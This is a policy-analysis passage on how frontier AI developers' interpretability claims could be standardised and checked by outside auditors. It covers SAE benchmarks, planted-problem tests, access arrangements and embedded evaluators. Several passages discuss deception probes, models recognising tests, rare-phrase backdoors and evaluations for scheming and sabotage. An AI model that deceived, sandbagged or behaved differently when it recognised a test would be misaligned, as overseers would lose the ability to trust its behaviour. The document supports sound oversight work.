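A standard could require every developer to train the same type of SAE, on the same text and at the same relative depth, and to score it in the same way. The closest precedent is *SAEBench*, for which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They standardised the training and scored the SAEs on eight measures, including loss recovery, how well a language model can describe the features, and whether separate concepts get separate features.

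The measures favoured different designs. A design called Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, though it was slightly worse on the traditional measures of reconstruction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but in most designs they also had more features with unexplained gaps, such as a feature for words starting with S that ignores some of those words. A regulator that chose a single measure would miss some of these faults, and which ones it missed would depend on the measure.

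Some of the measures were unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, which he helped write. He ran each one five times on the same sparse autoencoder with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For automated descriptions of features, the required gap was 0.016, which is small enough to be useful. For one version of the targeted probe perturbation test, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

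Chanin advises against using that test and another, spurious correlation removal. On some settings, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a dictionary of perfectly correct features below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. In a further experiment, only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

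A regulator that wrote SAEBench into a rule in 2025 would therefore have been collecting two discredited measures by May 2026. This supports Amodei's worry about naming methods in law. Requiring a particular tool can also be expensive for developers, since some cost much more than SAEs. Training cross-layer transcoders, which attribution graphs can use as a replacement for part of the model, took about 3,844 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for a model with nine billion parameters. A frontier developer could afford that, but the cost would be much higher for its own models, and it might have to spend the money on a tool its researchers consider inferior.

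### Letting developers choose methods but sharing the task

Developers could also choose their own methods and all be scored on the same task. Three other benchmarks work roughly like this. MIB measures how well methods find the circuits or variables that cause a behaviour, and AxBench measures how well they detect a concept or steer a model towards it. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact without disturbing related ones. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues added to SAEBench, researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

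A shared task lets researchers compare methods that have no loss recovery score, such as prompting. Researchers have used the AxBench benchmark to compare prompting with SAEs, probes and fine-tuning. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs were not competitive.

Shared tasks need good controls, because a tool can score well for the wrong reason. On RAVEL, SAEs whose directions researchers set at random and then froze or barely let change scored 0.73, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. In a chess experiment, an SAE scored 0.52 and appeared to recover much of the board from a layer that held little information about it. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess.

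It is not clear that any frontier developer reports scores on MIB, SAEBench, AxBench or RAVEL for its flagship models. None of the Anthropic findings described earlier included such a score. The companies' researchers know about these benchmarks, since Nanda and a member of Anthropic's staff helped write SAEBench. But the benchmarks were designed to compare methods, and a method that can separate different facts about Paris may be poor at finding a model's concealed aim.

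Finding planted problems would be a task more relevant to safety. Each developer would plant an agreed list of problems in copies of its own model and mix these with clean copies that had received similar but harmless training. Investigators would then examine all the copies without knowing which were clean. The rules would cap the share of clean copies that investigators could wrongly flag, perhaps at 5%, because otherwise a team could find every problem by flagging every copy.

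The share of planted problems that a developer finds is a figure a non-specialist could understand, but measuring it precisely would take many copies of the model. If one developer found 30 of 40 planted problems (75%) and another found 24 (60%), the gap could easily be chance. With 160 planted copies each, the same gap would be good evidence of a real difference. Each planted copy would require further training of a frontier model, and the investigators would also have to examine a similar number of clean copies.

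Making the planted problems equivalent is harder. The same training documents could produce a strong habit in one company's model and a faint one in another's, and the strong habit would be easier to find. Developers could adjust the training until each model showed the behaviour equally often and denied it equally firmly. But one model might still store the habit in a few distinctive features while another spread it more widely. *AuditBench* found large differences in difficulty between training methods even on a single base model. Developers would also have an incentive to plant problems that are easy to find, because that would raise their scores.

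Reports would be easier to compare if developers also stated how many planted problems investigators found through chat alone. Suppose one developer finds 75% with its internal tools and 65% through chat alone, while another finds 60% and 25%. The first finds a larger share of its own model's planted problems in total, the figure readers interested in overall safety would look at. Readers interested in interpretability would look at the gain from internal tools, which is 10 percentage points for the first developer and 35 for the second.

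Alternatively, all developers could test their tools on the same open model with the same planted problems. This would cost less and avoid the need to match the problems, but the results might not carry over to the developers' own models. Some of SAEBench's measures behaved differently on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and both are much smaller than frontier models.

### Comparing a developer's successive models

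The easiest option is to compare each developer's new models only with its own earlier ones. The same staff can run the same tests on each model, and the company has the weights it needs to train a crosscoder on both the old and new models. A reader could then see, for example, whether unspoken awareness of being tested had risen since the last release, without knowing how any other company measures it.

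Results for successive models are comparable only if the method stays the same, but Anthropic changed its suppression experiment between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A developer that improves its method could run both the old and new versions on one model. Suppose the old method finds awareness in 4% of conversations with model A and 6% with model B, and the new method finds it in 9% with model C. Readers would see a steady rise. If the new method also gives 9% for model B, awareness probably did not rise between B and C.

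This comparison doesn't show which company is more careful. A developer that starts with very poor tools could report impressive progress every year and still be far behind its competitors, so the comparison would do little to encourage the race to the top that Amodei hoped for.

### How comparable other safety reports are

Developers' more established safety documents are also hard to compare. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but differ in terminology, processes and who makes decisions, and each company largely decides how much detail to disclose. They also often omit what counts as a risk and why thresholds are set where they are. Ziosi and colleagues recommend tying thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm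 so that readers can compare them.

Ordinary evaluation reports have similar gaps, even though outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. Ghosh and colleagues found that half of the benchmarks had documentation covering no more than about 11% of the items in their reporting scheme. Where they could compare a developer's report with an outsider's, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

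One of their remedies, tracing each score to the exact test behind it, would suit interpretability well. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" becomes a claim about accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version. A developer could likewise trace "90% of deception detected" to a definition of deception, a set of transcripts, a layer, a cut-off and a scoring rule. Two figures would be directly comparable only if all of these matched.

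### What to standardise now

A standard can already specify how developers count and record their results, but it cannot yet settle what a feature means or how well a test set represents real deception. The table applies this distinction to the template's more technical fields.

| Field | Could be standard now | Can only be described |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version examined, and whether it is the released one | How later changes might affect the finding |
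| Method | Type of tool, layer examined and total number of layers | Why staff chose that tool and layer |
| Data | Number and source of cases | What counts as deception, with examples |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms, at the developer's cut-off and at one common false-alarm rate | How closely the cases resemble natural deception |
| Baselines | Results for a random component and a monitor that reads only text | Why other comparisons were left out |
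| Causal test | Raw scores before and after each intervention | Whether the control behaviours were suitable |
| Stability | Number of repeat runs and the spread of scores | Whether a feature matches one in another company's model |
| Unexplained share | Original, reconstructed and ablated losses, with both zeros and averages as baselines | What the missing part might contain |
| Negative results | Number of analyses run, and the result of each | Why an analysis failed |

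Error rates would benefit most from standardisation. If every developer reported the share of deceptive transcripts its probe catches when set to flag 1% of honest ones, none could improve its figure just by lowering the cut-off. The test sets would still differ, so the figures wouldn't be enough to rank companies. Scores for finding planted problems might eventually allow a ranking, but developers would first have to show that the problems are about equally hard to find in each model.

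## How could an outsider check a disclosure?

Shared counting rules help readers only if developers report their counts truthfully. The invented developer in the template example says its probe caught 18 of 20 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged 49 of 980 honest ones. A reader of the system card can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether anyone ran the probe on those transcripts.

For such a figure, an outsider can check whether the developer accurately reported what it did and found, and whether the result supports the safety claim based on it. The evaluator METR found problems of both kinds when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's larger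 complaint, which checking the figures alone would have missed, was that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

### Five checks, from reading documents to planting a problem

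The easiest check is for completeness. An outsider can compare a system card with the developer's framework, using only public documents, and list the promised analyses that are missing. Finding analyses that the developer ran but never mentioned requires internal records. If a company trained ten probes and reported the best, the other nine may exist only in a researcher's folder. Computing records won't help much, because training a probe can take minutes on one machine. Staff could instead log each planned analysis with an outside party before running it, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they recruit patients. The log would reveal that nine results were missing, but not whether the reported one was correct. Staff could also try analyses informally first and log only those that looked promising.

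An outsider can also trace a claim to the developer's logs and code. For the figure of 18 out of 20, this means finding the 20 transcripts, their human labels, the probe's score for each and the code that counted the detections. The outsider needs documents, code and staff who will answer questions, but not the model. Tracing shows whether the published figure matches the developer's records, so it catches miscounts and results from the wrong version of the model. It misses consistently falsified records and does not show whether the method was any good.

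The volume of records is a practical obstacle. Three outside researchers who investigated this year's hack of Hugging Face had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

An outsider who can re-run an analysis has less need to trust the logs. This takes some computing time and access to the stated version of the model, the stored probe and the stored transcripts. The outsider runs the probe on the transcripts and checks whether it flags the same 67. Steering experiments may give different results each time because model outputs are usually partly random, so both sides should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure. A successful re-run shows that the method produces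 the reported number, but it also reproduces any mistake in the method, including mislabelled transcripts.

To find out whether the safety claim is true, an outsider usually has to run analyses that the developer did not. The outsider could try the probe on new transcripts, choose different control behaviours for the specificity test or look for awareness of testing at another layer. Because the outsider picks the cases, the developer can't pick easy ones. This requires white-box access, skilled staff and probably weeks or months of work. Even then, the outsider will miss whatever current methods can't detect. Two teams that use the same kind of probe may agree because both probes miss the same things.

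The most demanding check is a planted-problem test that outsiders design and run. They fine-tune flaws into copies of the model and see whether the developer's own interpretability staff find them. This requires the developer's permission to fine-tune the model and a lot of the staff's time. The result shows how good the people and tools behind all the developer's other claims are. However, staff who know they are being tested may work harder than usual, so it would be better to slip the flawed copies into their routine work, as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. A team that finds planted flaws could also still miss one that arose naturally, for the reasons given earlier.

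### What re-running 20 results can show

Suppose that a developer reports several hundred results and 10% of them are wrong, meaning that a re-run would give a materially different number. An auditor re-runs 20 results chosen at random. Each has a 90% chance of being right, so:

P(at least one wrong result) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The auditor has about an 88% chance of drawing at least one wrong result. The chance is slightly higher with a short list, because the auditor never draws the same result twice. If 6 of 60 results are wrong, it is about 92%.

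A sample of 20 is much less useful when errors are rare. If 1% of the results are wrong, the chance that the sample includes one falls to 18%, and the auditor would have to re-run about 300 results to raise it to 95%. Finding no errors in 20 re-runs is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a wrong result. If it does so only half the time, the 88% chance falls to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

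Re-running a random sample of results is a good way to detect general carelessness but a bad way to find one important falsehood. Suppose 199 of 200 results are right, and the wrong one is the reason the developer considered the model safe to release. A random sample of 20 will include it only one time in ten. The auditor should therefore re-run every result that the release decision depended on, then a random sample of the rest. The developer should have to submit its full list of results before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't withdraw the ones it is unsure about.

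### Access without a copy of the weights

Developers have a strong reason to refuse white-box access, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Many audits have therefore relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors miss when they can only query a system and see its outputs. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. They can't study the parts of a system separately. When a dangerous request fails, for example, they may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

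*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum that any audit needs. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any type of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is weaker if the model recognises tests. The disagreement over black-box access hardly matters for claims about model internals, because outputs alone can't confirm what a verbaliser or a probe found in a model's activations.

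Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access allows, including interpretability analysis and fine-tuning. They suggest providing deeper access through software interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements like those in other audited industries. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to deny auditors access to the weights, although it does justify controlling how they use them.

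In the simplest arrangement, auditors work at the developer's offices on its machines, and the developer reviews whatever they take out. The developer can then see which tests they run, and it controls the equipment that produces the results.

With a supervised interface, auditors can work from elsewhere. They might send a program that applies a probe at a chosen layer to 1,000 transcripts, and the developer's servers would run it and return the scores. The interface has to limit what it returns, because activations can reveal weights. Many steps inside a neural network multiply a list of numbers *x* by a fixed table of weights *W*:

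y = Wx

If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, 10,000 sufficiently different pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to work out all of *W*. An interface that returned unlimited raw activations could therefore leak the model piece by piece. One that returned only scores and averages, and limited how many it returned, would leak much less.

A secure computing environment can let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions in advance. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the auditor loads the tests, and the machine releases only the outputs they have agreed on. Both sides have to trust the hardware and the software that enforces the rules. Doing this for a frontier model that runs across many chips would also take a good deal of engineering.

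All these arrangements also need proof that the tested model is the one customers use. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The auditor records the hash of the tested model and compares it with the hash of the model on the developer's public servers. Security hardware on those servers has to calculate and sign the second hash, because otherwise the developer could send the string the auditor expects.

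Matching hashes prove only that the weights are the same. The developer may still have changed the filters, the tools or the model's standing instructions. Companies also often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The auditor would then have to record a hash for each compressed version and repeat some tests on it. An easier spot check is to send the same unusual prompts to the public service and the tested copy and compare the answers. This would probably detect a completely different model but could miss a slightly retrained one.

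Readers also need to know how much access an auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, and auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. At the lowest level, an audit lasts a few weeks to a few months. Auditors get black-box access to several versions of the model, including its written reasoning and the probabilities behind its outputs, and they can read safety documents and interview staff. At the next level, auditors spend months on the work and get unredacted safety cases, some access to the system's internals and some continuous monitoring.

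An auditor at the lowest level could use documents and interviews to trace a probe's reported results, but couldn't re-run the probe. A company could truthfully advertise this audit next to a system card full of activation findings that no outsider had tested.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Outside reviewers have examined several frontier models and risk reports, mostly through documents, conversations and outputs. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had redacted from the public report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This material allowed METR to trace claims and challenge the reasoning, but not to re-run an analysis of activations.

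METR had closer access to the models of four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could publish. In another exercise, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems by attacking it for three weeks, rather than just reviewing the company's account of it. METR reports that the employee discovered several new vulnerabilities.

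Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets testers use their own methods.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need to be involved earlier, pointing out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Tests of the final version also come too late to prevent harm during internal use, reveal little about the company's own monitoring and procedures, and may be distorted by evaluation awareness.

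Outside evaluators cannot always rely on voluntary access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A few days later, Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators on its premises.

The materials METR and Apollo describe for these reviews include documents, transcripts, written reasoning and test results, but no activations. The reviews affect how credible some of the companies' broader safety claims are, but they provide almost no independent evidence on the findings about model internals in Anthropic's system cards.

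### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Two months later, both companies had arrangements in place, but on quite different terms. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the accounts by Apollo Research and thezvi.

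| Evaluator and company | Scale | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of the company's risk assessment teams | Some redactions, including details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Covers one training run in its first phase |
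| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Cannot publish findings about models in internal use only |
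| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most promising for checking claims about a model's internals. If METR can use tools for reading activations, it could re-run the analyses in a system card and try others. It can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. However, the redaction of architecture details could remove information that readers may need, such as a probe's layer and the model's total number of layers. METR can at least explain what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

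OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones notes that the METR assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

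Restrictions on publishing what is said in conversations could make it hard to check whether a disclosure is complete. Suppose an OpenAI employee mentions to Apollo that nine other probes failed. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose announced task is to analyse model internals. But its work is closer to engineering help than to an audit, because it mainly serves the researchers whose claims an auditor would check. It therefore doesn't count as outside confirmation of what OpenAI reports.

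### Legal powers and plans in December 2026

A company can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement, so the most sceptical outsiders want a public body with legal powers. Of the jurisdictions discussed here, the European Union has the clearest such powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself and request corrective measures. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention activations, but "other technical means" could reasonably include them. With that access, the AI Office could run new analyses even if the developer objected. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Martino Lena regards access as only a first step, because developers still define much of what they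 report on.

US states have gone further than the federal government in making binding rules. Scott Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California itself needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits. An audit of whether a company followed its own framework would cover interpretability only if the framework made a commitment about it. A registry of auditors in California could help the state set standards for auditors' skills and independence, but it wouldn't by itself give them access to a model. It is unclear whether either measure had led to an examination of a model's internals by December 2026.

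Litigation might also let an outsider check a disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records that OpenAI would never give an embedded assessor. But a lawsuit concerns particular past harms, and it would be a slow way to check a system card.

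In September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the company's pilot as support for that commitment.

The government also tests models, but in secret, so even an excellent federal test of a model's internals would currently tell the public very little. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential, and that neither side has to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the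 government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments. She accepts that some technical findings should be classified, but wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome.

The most detailed plan for federal examiners comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The plan, set out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government staff would test the models, and a permanent team would examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

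The plan distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its published framework) from adequacy (whether the framework meets federal standards). This is close to the distinction between honest reporting and support for a safety claim. If a developer promised in its framework to run a deception probe before each release, a compliance examiner would check that staff ran it and reported the result, while an adequacy examiner would ask whether a probe that misses most deceptions by omission is good enough. ARI would require developers to explain in their frameworks why their evaluation methods are sufficient, which would give examiners an argument to test.

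ARI thinks the government must do all of this itself at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. If one emerges, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier of its choice. Later, the government could assign a second verifier to replace its own examination, though it would always keep some examinations and every judgement about adequacy. The plan has no legal force. Congress is considering other measures, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would introduce independent audits.

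Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, too. The comparison fits practical arrangements such as desks and laptops, but Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

### Independence, staffing and secrecy

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part.

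Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Public funding, or a levy on all large developers that an independent body distributes, would reduce this conflict of interest. Neither would help much if the developer could still choose its own evaluator.

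Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious about talking to auditors, who would then be less likely to learn of an analysis that the company left out of its disclosure. A law protecting employees who answer an accredited auditor's questions could help.

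Even well-funded evaluators would struggle to find enough people. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site. METR and Apollo have six people each in their new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, and those people have much more to examine than interpretability. Re-running a probe is fairly routine once the developer has provided the model and code, but designing a new test of a frontier model's activations requires skills that few people outside the companies have. ARI expects a government examiner to run short of capacity before expertise, but for interpretability both may be scarce. An audit body could start by re-running the few results that matter most to a release decision and use the planted-problem tests only occasionally.

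Secrecy makes disclosures hard to check even when the evaluators are independent and capable. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers would then have to trust the evaluators, which Cotra hoped publishing the evidence would make unnecessary.

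Some secrecy is useful because held-out test data must stay hidden from the developer. But an auditor can keep transcripts private and still publish how many there were, who labelled them, how many the probe missed and which checks the developer refused. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's executives can compare them with the published version.
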